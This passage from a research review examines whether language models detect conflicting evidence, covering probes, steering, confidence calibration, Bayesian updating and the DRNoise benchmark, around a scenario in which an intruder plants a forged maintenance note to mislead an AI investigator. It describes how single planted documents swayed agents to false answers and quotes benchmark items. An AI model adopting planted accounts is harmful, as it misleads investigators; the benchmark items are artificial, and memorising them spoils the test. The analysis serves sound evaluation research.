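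A second piece of evidence for this difference is weaker. The clashing sentence had higher perplexity, meaning it was harder for the models to predict, in the incoherent version than in the coherent one, and the increase was larger for settings than for traits. But the setting sentences were harder to predict even in the coherent stories, and the proportional increase was about the same. On the original 18 pairs, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings.

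### Other things a probe can read

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of inputs, which may not be the conflict. Yang and colleagues made the consistent version of each input mostly by deleting evidence. For misinformation, they removed the false pieces; for perspective, the opposing stance; and for ambiguity, all but one of the people who share a name. The consistent inputs therefore tend to be shorter, and a probe could score well by detecting the length of the text or the number of documents. That might also explain why probes could detect ambiguity conflicts, where the difference in the text is obvious, so early.

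Length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also deleted articles to make the consistent versions of the slanted news, and the probes performed near chance on that data. However, news articles vary so much in length that a missing one may be harder to detect. A better comparison would replace the conflicting document with one of similar length that agrees with the others.

The Mary stories avoid that problem but have another, which de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. Incoherent events are also unexpected, so the probes may have learned to recognise surprise instead of incoherence. A plot twist is surprising without contradicting anything, and an investigator's logs contain many rare but legitimate events.

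In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measured how far such shortcuts can go, using two experiments with small models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the first, models wrote conclusions to logic problems, and probes seemed to predict from the activations which conclusions were correct. A classifier that saw only ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well or better. On a 4-billion-parameter model with carefully checked labels, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The models' mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without looking inside the model.

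In the second experiment, models had to answer yes or no to whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached an AUC of about 0.96. To test whether the probe's result depended on the premises, the researchers removed them, and the AUC fell only to 0.82. Much of the signal came from the conclusion alone, since a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. When the false conclusions used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. For those cases, the activations did contain information about how the statements fit together.

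### From the activations to the answer

Villuri and colleagues also found that Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although the answer to half of them was "no". Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without any probe, but "yes" always scored higher. When the researchers moved the cut-off between the two answers to a value chosen on other problems, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the output scores had an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing.

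This fits the earlier results in which the wording of a request changed how readily GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 reported a contradiction. It also suggests an easier remedy than a probe, since developers can often read output probabilities without access to activations. But these models were asked directly about validity. A model calculating someone's tax isn't asked for a "yes" or "no" about the facts, so there is no cut-off to move.

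Some information in a model's activations doesn't show up in its output. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions that have no proper answer, including natural questions that rest on a false assumption. Classifiers trained on the models' outputs could barely tell these from answerable questions, with scores of 0.50 to 0.54, but a probe on the activations detected much of the difference.

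A probe trained to detect falsehoods may not be a reliable detector of contradictions. In August 2026, a small exploratory experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B compared ordinary falsehoods with statements that could not possibly be true. When asked, the model labelled 12 of 15 merely false statements as contradictions. A probe trained to tell true from false separated impossible statements from true ones (AUC 0.93) but not from false ones (0.20, worse than chance). A second probe, trained on impossibility, perfectly separated impossible statements from merely false ones on new topics. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations, meaning different weighted combinations of the same numbers. Impossible statements also lay close to nonsensical ones. Even a probe trained on single impossible statements might miss the conflict in the backup02 case, because each record is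 possible alone.

### Whether the model "knows"

A high AUC shows that someone could predict from the activations whether an input contains a conflict, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. The model could encode the conflict as a by-product of reading the text and never use it, in which case it would be misleading to say the model knows about the conflict. Claiming that the model registered the conflict and ignored it also requires evidence that the signal can affect behaviour.

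Steering can provide such evidence, but it can also mislead. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested 18 model variants with up to 9 billion parameters on contradictions such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob". Twelve of them detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Steering raised accuracy on them to 100%. But the same steering cut Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions where the second statement does follow from the first, because it had simply pushed the model to answer "contradiction".

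Yang and colleagues' steering is less open to this objection. They used no labels to find the direction, and the answers to questions like the one about Alvaro Mata are names, so a push towards one label can't explain the gains on temporal conflicts. It could explain some of the gain on inferential conflicts if steering made the models choose "uncertain" more often. Their results show that a steered model can weigh documents differently, but they are little evidence of whether it had noticed the conflict.

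Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, provide better evidence that models can have an internal signal and not act on it. They gave models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which requires dividing by zero. The models often answered anyway. A single direction in their activations separated these questions from answerable ones before the models began to write. Steering along that direction made the models more or less likely to treat the questions as invalid, depending on its sign and strength, and random directions had no such effect. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models recognise the problem but that this recognition does not trigger a refusal. However, two documents that disagree may not produce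 the same kind of signal as a question that is impossible in itself.

### Reading conflicts with a second model

A probe can be useful even when it is unclear what information the model represents internally. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave a separate "observer" model a text followed by a new sentence, and trained a probe on its activations to detect sentences that the text does not support. The method does not depend on which model or person wrote the sentence.

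On summaries of news articles, the probe reached an F1 score of up to 0.99. On 2,000 short stories written to end in logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut, it scored 0.75. A simple measure of shared words scored 0.66, about the same as flagging every story would if half of them are contradictory. Using a larger observer model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, raised the probe's score to 0.84. An investigator could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's report against the logs, although the probe would learn any shortcut in its training examples.

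## Whether confidence falls when the evidence conflicts

Users can rarely inspect a model's activations, but they can ask how confident it is. That stated confidence would help an investigator if it fell whenever the records disagreed, even when the model did not mention the disagreement. To test for this, researchers need to know how much confidence should change, and in some comparisons it should rise.

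### What confidence ought to do

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

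In the backup02 case, the claim that the 01:40 copy was planned work starts at a probability of 50%. The example assumes that the maintenance note is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The directory log is evidence against the claim, and the table gives two possible strengths for that evidence.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the copy was planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
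| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The note | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The note, and a log entry nine times likelier if the claim is false | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The note, and a log entry three times likelier if the claim is false | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The log should lower confidence from 90% in both cases, but in the last row confidence is still higher than it was before any evidence. A study that compares conflicting evidence with no evidence may therefore find that confidence rises, and the rise may be correct.

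The 90% assumes that nobody forges notes. Suppose planned work produces such a note in 90% of cases and unplanned copying does so in 10%, which gives the ratio of nine. If a false claim also has an even chance of being backed by a forged note, notes appear in 55% of false cases, and the ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.55, or about 1.6. The probability of the claim given the note alone is then only about 62%. If the log entry counts nine to one against the claim, the probability drops to 15%, compared with 50% if forgery is ignored.

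The frequency of honest notes also matters. If planned work produced a note in only 45% of cases and unplanned copying in 5%, the ratio without forgery would still be nine. But with the same forger, the claim's probability given the note would be 46%, slightly lower than with no note.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the records are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one record gives no further information about the other. Copies are not independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much confidence related reports justify when each is right 65% of the time. Starting from 50%, three agreeing reports with independent errors should raise confidence to 86%, while three copies of one report should raise it only to 65%. For reports that share a source but sometimes err separately, the paper's weights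 imply 74% when the correlation between errors is 0.3 and 69% when it is 0.6. An intruder should therefore gain nothing by pasting the maintenance note into a ticket and an email, although Naphade found that repeating one document in different words did sway models.

The order of the records shouldn't matter either, because multiplication gives the same product both ways.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define a requirement called evidence-state calibration: a model must be well calibrated and must also change its confidence whenever the evidence changes its chance of answering correctly.

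### How researchers measure confidence

Researchers measure stated confidence simply by asking the model for a number, or for a phrase that stands for a range of numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, and offers ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

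Token probability comes from the model's scores for possible next words. If the answer must be yes or no, researchers convert the scores for those two words into probabilities that add up to 100%. They can also run the model many times and count how often it gives the same answer, which doesn't require access to the scores.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. With two answers, it is 1 bit when each has 50% and 0 when one has all the probability. With more answers, researchers often divide the entropy by its largest possible value to get a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth measure, the margin, is the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

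| Probability of the chosen answer | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 6.9 |

The margin can change a lot when the probability barely does. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much margin as raising it from 50% to about 91%, so a study can report a large increase in certainty that no user would notice.

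Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely for the same answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On a hard ten-choice test, Google's Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time. Its error was 0.497 for token probability and 0.783 for stated confidence, which implies that it typically claimed to be about 94% sure.

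A model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer can also move differently. In a pilot test in *Not One Belief* (2026), there were 172 cases out of 200 in which the probability of Qwen2.5 7B's answer rose during a conversation but its stated confidence did not. In 51 of those, stated confidence fell. The fall did not appear in other model families, so researchers can't simply convert one measure into the other.

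### When the reliability of each report is known

Models might fail to adjust their confidence because they can't do the arithmetic. Shao and colleagues tested this in late 2026 with 2,976 invented cases. In each case, two sources made three reports apiece about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the sources could disagree. The prompt gave the starting probability, how often reports are right, and how one source's reports depend on each other, so a short program could calculate the exact answer.

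Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.702 independent reports, the models' answers implied weights of 1.700 and 1.702.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement. It treated three copies of one report as worth about 2.9 separate reports, which would take it from 50% to about 86% when the right answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, staying too close to the starting probability. Its answers moved only about 28% as far as they should have in log-odds, so evidence that justifies moving from 50% to 90% would take it to only about 65%. Opus and Sol used some reasoning before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the difference.

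The researchers also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source, a common remedy for double counting. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved away from the correct ones. Haiku's answers got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. A general warning against double counting can therefore make an accurate model less accurate.

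Real records don't come with likelihood ratios. The backup02 file, for example, doesn't include how much more likely a maintenance note is when the work was planned than when it wasn't, so the model has to estimate it. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to check such estimates for consistency. Researchers ask the model for the probability of the claim before it sees the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They then calculate the final probability from those numbers and compare it with the one the model gives.

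*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, but that all the models tested changed their probabilities too little. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found a roughly threefold difference in how far models moved towards the truth after 16 short pieces of scientific evidence. Qwen3 without reasoning moved farthest, the equivalent of going from 50% to about 73%. Claude Opus 5 moved least, the equivalent of going from 50% to 58%, though this is a fault only if the evidence justified a larger change.

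### Two health pages that disagree

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, May 2026) provides the most direct test of confidence under conflict. It uses 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. In one pair, a page warns that vaping may cause "popcorn lung", and the other says that vaping is harmless.

They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and read the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Confidence was the larger of the two, so it could not fall below 50%. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. These are the averages over the six models:

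| Pages in the prompt | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Right page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Right page, then wrong page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Wrong page, then right page | 71.4% | 0.168 |

When the right page came before the wrong one, accuracy was the same as with no pages. Reversing the order, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 11 points.

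The next table gives the change in average confidence, in percentage points, when the researchers added a second page that contradicted the first.

| Model | Right page added before the wrong one | Right page added after the wrong one | Wrong page added after the right one | Wrong page added before the right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.7 | −3.0 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Meditron3 8B | +0.2 | −1.7 | −7.8 | −9.7 |
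| Phi-4 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.5 | +1.5 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.6 | +1.3 | −10.4 | −10.7 |

Adding a wrong page to a right one lowered confidence in every model, whichever page came first, but usually by much too little. When the wrong page came first, accuracy fell by 13 to 27 points compared with the right page alone, while confidence fell by only 2 to 11. Qwen3 4B was the worst case, losing 22 points of accuracy but only 1.7 points of confidence. Qwen3.5 9B, the newest model in the test, lost 13 points of accuracy and 10.7 of confidence, which is close to what good calibration requires.

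When the researchers added a right page before a wrong one, Phi-4 and the three Qwen models became more certain, whether measured by probability, entropy or margin. Probability rose by less than 3 percentage points, partly because the models were already nearly certain. Qwen3 8B's margin increased by 3.9 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 50, but its probability rose by only 2.5 points.

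Reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4% of answers for Qwen3.5 9B, 25.2% for Phi-4, and 18.6% on average across the models. Yang and colleagues found a similar bias towards the first document in activations. Average confidence differed by only 0.3 to 2.2 points between the two orders, so a user who saw only one order would have no hint that the other would have produced a different answer.

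The changed answers matter more if the models were confident in them, as Qwen3 8B was in one published example. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, it answered "yes" with the right page first and "no" with the wrong page first, and its confidence rounded to 100% both times. For Qwen3 4B with the wrong page first, the published accuracy of 73% and calibration error of 0.249 also imply high confidence, about 98% on average.

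The cholesterol pages may not contradict each other. One states that workouts raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, a different kind of fat. The other states that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". Both could be true, so a careful answer would explain what each page describes, but the test allowed only "yes" or "no".

### Does certainty follow the dominant document?

Han and colleagues suggest that a model's certainty often depends on which document dominates its answer, rather than on the contradiction. Their main evidence is the four models that grew more certain. But the increase could be justified if a model already had the right answer.

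Suppose a model starts 82% sure of the right answer, the average accuracy without any pages, and treats each page as nine-to-one evidence.

1. After reading only the wrong page, it gives the right answer 34%, so it answers wrongly with 66% confidence.
2. After reading the right page too, it returns to 82% for the right answer. Its confidence has risen from 66% to 82%, even though the evidence now conflicts.
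3. If it had read only the right page, it would have been 98% sure. Adding the wrong page would then have lowered its confidence to 82%.

This model follows Bayes' rule perfectly, yet its confidence falls compared with the right page alone and rises compared with the wrong page alone, as Han and colleagues describe. The direction of the changes therefore can't settle the question.

The order of the pages can help distinguish between the explanations, because a model following Bayes' rule would be equally certain in both orders. Phi-4 and Qwen3 4B became more certain when the right page came before the wrong one and less certain when it came after, which fits the researchers' interpretation. Qwen3.5 9B became more certain in both orders, by nearly the same amount, and the difference in its accuracy between orders (2.1 points) could be due to chance. For this model, sound prior knowledge is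 the better explanation.

Qwen3 8B also became more certain whichever page came first, but its answers depended heavily on the order. Without any pages, it was right 85.5% of the time, but its confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

The size of the changes is also a problem for the Bayesian explanation. In the example, confidence rises by 16 points when the right page arrives, but the largest real rise was 2.5 points. Confidence had little room to rise because a single wrong page had already made it far too high. The averages imply a confidence of up to 88% with only the wrong page, although fewer than half of the answers were right.

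These results are harder to interpret because every prompt that included a page also included an instruction to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeated the wrong page was following instructions, and its confidence may have been about what was on the page. Splitting the results by whether each model answered correctly without pages would test prior knowledge better than the averages do.

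### Using confidence to decide when to abstain

If confidence fell reliably under conflict, a system could answer only the questions it was most confident about and abstain on the rest. With the wrong page first, abstaining this way raised accuracy by 5.9 points when the system answered 75% of the questions and by 9.7 points when it answered 25%. With only the wrong page, it slightly lowered accuracy.

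Han and colleagues improved on this by training a classifier to recognise confident but wrong answers and combining its score with the model's confidence. When the wrong page came first, accuracy on the most selective quarter of questions rose by a further 14.4 points on average.

However, they trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, using questions with known answers. A working system has no information about whether the wrong page came first. A version trained on drops in confidence, compared with when the model was given only the right page, instead of directly on wrong answers, did worse than confidence by itself.

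### Mixed evidence can raise confidence above the baseline

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether an earlier generation of models followed the principles of Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities. In this framework, evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability, disconfirms it if it lowers the probability, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged.

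An April 2025 paper reported results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions, each with a supporting text. The mixed evidence was the original text plus negated versions of half its sentences, giving two true sentences for every false one. The table gives stated confidence, then accuracy, in percent.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Original text | Mixed evidence |
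| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | 85.1 / 67.0 | 94.3 / 84.1 | 94.5 / 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trivia | 82.7 / 84.6 | 92.2 / 87.9 | 92.5 / 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, arithmetic | 74.0 / 7.8 | 99.8 / 95.1 | 94.9 / 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5 / 73.0 | 98.6 / 91.5 | 97.7 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 96.0 | 92.6 / 95.5 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.4 / 24.0 | 99.1 / 97.0 | 95.7 / 96.0 |

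Mixed evidence raised confidence above the no-evidence baseline in all six rows. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle contradictory evidence much as they handle the original, correct text. But accuracy also rose in all six rows, and most of the sentences supported the right answer, so confidence would be expected to rise under Bayes' rule.

Compared with the original text, the false sentences changed confidence on science and trivia by less than a point and accuracy by a point or less, so little drop in confidence was warranted. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 17 points but its confidence fell by only 5. An entirely false explanation raised the model's confidence on arithmetic from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

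In a further test on the science questions, Kim and colleagues added false sentences until there were as many false as true. Confidence and accuracy still did not change much. If the sentences were equally credible, they should have cancelled out. The models had probably learned the true ones in training, since they could answer most of these questions without any text. The order may also have helped, if the negated sentences came after the originals, as the researchers' description suggests. In the backup02 case, however, a model could not have learned in training when the account was created, and the planted note may come first.

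Kim and colleagues speculate that models handle conflict badly because their training text consists mostly of correct explanations and so contains little unreliable evidence. They did not test this.

### Other evidence conditions and newer models

Two studies from 2026 look at how uncertainty changes when the evidence changes. In *Confident but Conflicted* (June 2026), Qi and Lerman asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then wrote a counter-claim to its own position, and the researchers showed it back to the model with a source (from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization) and a type of evidence (from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial).

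For Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, they could also measure the entropy of the model's probabilities over the seven ratings. They subtracted the normalised entropy from 1 to get a measure of internal certainty, then compared it with stated confidence. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between two of the seven ratings has an internal certainty of about 0.64. If its stated confidence is 95%, it overstates its certainty by 0.31.

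In Qwen, ratings changed more when this gap was larger. In Llama, they instead changed more when entropy changed more. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and 0.19), so each measure accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in how far ratings moved, too little to predict whether a model is about to change its rating. The counter-claims contradicted the model's earlier position, not another document.

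In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (August 2026), Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each option in medical exam questions as true, false or unknown, and state their confidence. The models relied on their own knowledge for some requests. For others, they were given a chain of reasoning based on experts' explanations and had to treat it as their evidence. Supplying the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's abstention rate from 2.1% to 3.2% and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.3% to 3.6%. GPT-5.5's increase is about one answer in a hundred, though the researchers call the rates with reasoning substantially higher.

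When GPT-5.5 answered from its own knowledge, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.085, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. This recent model's confidence is therefore somewhat useful for ordinary questions. The study didn't include conflicting documents, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5's confidence would fall when the evidence conflicts.

Newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two were better calibrated than the person who took the same test, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

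### Why numbers are a poor gauge

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) found that Qwen3 4B's results differed greatly depending on how the model had to express its uncertainty. The model answered short puzzles with reasoning switched off. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The right response is that it might be. In other puzzles, the text ruled out both other boxes, so the model could be certain.

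The model had to choose one of three responses. The table shows the share of the 300 uncertain puzzles in which it wrongly claimed certainty.

| Form of the response | Wrongly certain |
| --- | --- |
| Words such as "is" or "might be" | 14% |
| A yes-or-no answer, or "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | 80% |

The scoring was lenient. The researchers counted any score below 5 as uncertain, so a model that always gave 4 would have had a perfect record on these puzzles.

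Part of the 80% may come from how the question was worded. The numeric version asked the model to score "the answer" without first writing one. If the model took the answer to be "impossible to tell", a score of 5 would be reasonable. Someone who wants a number should therefore have the model write its answer first, then ask for the probability that it is correct.

The researchers also found that Qwen3 4B is certain by default and has no separate internal mechanism for certainty. A small set of internal features overrides this default when the text leaves the answer open. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the word format and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" format, but only 1 of 241 in the numeric format, where the model kept answering 5. A model of this kind would sound certain if a conflict between records didn't activate such an override. That is riskier where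 software acts on the model's numeric answer, for example by locking an account above a set threshold.

These results cover one small model, and Mazzaccara and colleagues note that larger models are less overconfident and that step-by-step reasoning also reduces overconfidence. But other small models behave similarly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that are simply asked for a percentage state almost the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

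In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues traced part of the cause inside Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To isolate what drives the rating, the researchers took questions a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. They then looked for the parts of the model whose activations changed along with its preference for high ratings.

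A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the inflated confidence, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Removing the strongest 3,000 connections, fewer than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Steering the ten most important components reduced Qwen's calibration error on one dataset from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing the components' activations with average values reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

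The change may have lowered Llama's confidence on every answer without making the model much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, was 0.161 after the change. A model that was right on a fifth of the questions and always stated 20% confidence would have almost the same two scores. Zhao and colleagues also asked their questions without documents, so the study can't show whether corrected confidence would fall when records conflict.

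## False accounts with a flaw in them: flagged, adopted or explained away

A model whose stated confidence barely moves when records disagree gives an investigator little warning that one of them may be a lie. The warning then has to come from the answer itself. A direct test of whether it does needs three things:

1. A planted account with a flaw that a reader can discover, because other supplied evidence conflicts with it.
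2. A request that doesn't mention flaws, contradictions or doubtful sources. In the tax study, the same models flagged most contradictions when told to check the facts but rarely abstained when told only to calculate the tax.
3. A count of the answers that flag the conflict, adopt the false account without comment, or reconcile it with the evidence against it.

In the backup02 case, the planted account is the maintenance note, the flaw is its time of 01:40, and the request is "Was the 01:40 copy legitimate?" An answer that calls the copy a theft but never mentions the note needs a fourth category besides flagged, adopted and explained away, because it resolves the conflict in favour of the log without telling the reader there was one.

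The counts also need two comparisons. In the first, the intruder gives the time as 03:40, when the account did exist. If models adopt this version no more often than the flawed one, they are not using the flaw. In the second, the note is honest and agrees with the log, so any flag is a false alarm.

No published study appears to have given models a false story containing a contradiction, without mentioning contradictions in the request, and counted how often they explained the contradiction away. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. Its request did not mention contradictions, but it planted conflicting figures in legal files, such as a changed revenue figure, rather than a false story, and it counted only how often models flagged the conflicts.

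The data suggest that models rarely explained contradictions away. When one model worked alone, its report contained both conflicting figures in 18.3% of cases and one figure or neither in the other 82%. The grader credited a correct flag in 16.2% of cases. A report that explains a difference away would normally give both figures, and 16.2% is close to 18.3%, so few reports probably did this, though the two measures may not cover exactly the same cases.

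### Plot holes in human stories

Fiction makes a convenient test, because a story answers to no outside facts and its flaws have to show in the text. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, wrote plot holes into human-written stories in five steps:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
2. A model rewrites the story with one of those facts reversed, and changes whatever else has to change with it.
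3. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. A model looks at the altered lines and judges whether they contradict the rest. The story stays in only if the model says yes in at least four runs out of five.
5. At least three people judge whether the error is real, and the majority decides.

If the first of three acts makes a character left-handed, for instance, the other two may depend on her being right-handed. The later acts then agree with each other and contradict only the first. Many planted accounts would likewise be consistent in themselves and contradicted only by something another person wrote earlier.

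About 70% of the edited stories passed the last step. The test set has 207 of them and 207 unaltered stories, with an average length of 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words. A model first had to say whether the story contains an error. For a stricter score, it also had to quote at least one sentence from each side of the contradiction. These are the percentages for some of the models, all from 2024 and early 2025:

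| Reader | Short stories, right verdict | Short stories, right verdict and sentences | Long stories, right verdict | Long stories, right verdict and sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| o1 | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| People (nine English students) | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |
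| A program that always answers "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories, but on long ones the best model did barely better than a program that never reports an error. This drop in performance may not apply to current models. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found every contradiction in far longer stories, although those contradictions were blatant.

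Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its verdicts from 55% to 63% correct, but its stricter score fell from 52% to 47%. The models also flagged things that weren't errors, such as a character who only pretends to be kind. People rarely did this and mostly missed details instead.

Sclar and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in model-written text, with a second request to verify each finding. It flagged 31% of 200 original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. It also flagged 14% of a set of short tales and between 27% and 53% of their modern retellings. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep.

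These rates are rough, because the detector gave the wrong verdict on about a quarter of the test stories. The comparison for summaries is the weaker of the two, since the originals were longer and the detector did worse on long stories. But the dragon example is still relevant to evidence, because if one model summarizes a set of true records and another reads only the summary, the second model may find a contradiction that nobody introduced on purpose.

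### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise*, a July 2026 benchmark, doesn't tell the model to find a flaw, as a plot-hole test does. Each of its 100 tasks gives a research agent, a model that searches for documents by itself, a question with one right answer. No document states that answer. The agent has to work it out from low-level records, and either of two separate sets of records is enough to do so. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that states a different answer.

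One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The first set of records gives certificate expiry dates and shipment schedules and arrivals, and the second contains payment and gate records. Both sets lead to Brindle Components. The added document, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication instead. Refuting the review takes less work than finding the answer, because one late shipment would rule out Orison, while identifying Brindle requires checking every candidate.

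The table shows accuracy with and without the false document, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks a model solved without that document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
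| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that could do the tasks lost 66 to 88 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3 32B lost only 7, but its accuracy was already low. Accuracy also fell with a different agent program, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22% with GPT-5.4.

The agents mostly failed to compare the claim with the records. GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one true record in every task. But it made 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1 without the false document, and it collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45.

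A formula in *DRNoise* shows how much damage early stopping can do by itself. Suppose an agent needs *m* more steps to refute the false claim, stops before each step with probability *s*, and never errs once it has the refutation. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 4, that is 59%, even if the agent answers every question correctly when no false document is present. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before it uses up the budget.

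Early stopping can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.4, though. In 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer, it had already retrieved a complete set of records. It had a complete set in 16 tasks, so it gave the false answer in at least 10 of those. When the researchers skipped the search and put all the records in the prompt with the false document, it gave the false answer in only 8 of 100 tasks. Records may be harder to use when they arrive over several searches, or the search tool may have cut out the decisive lines when it shortened excerpts to 512 tokens.

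The researchers tried several other changes on GPT-5.4, each in a single run:

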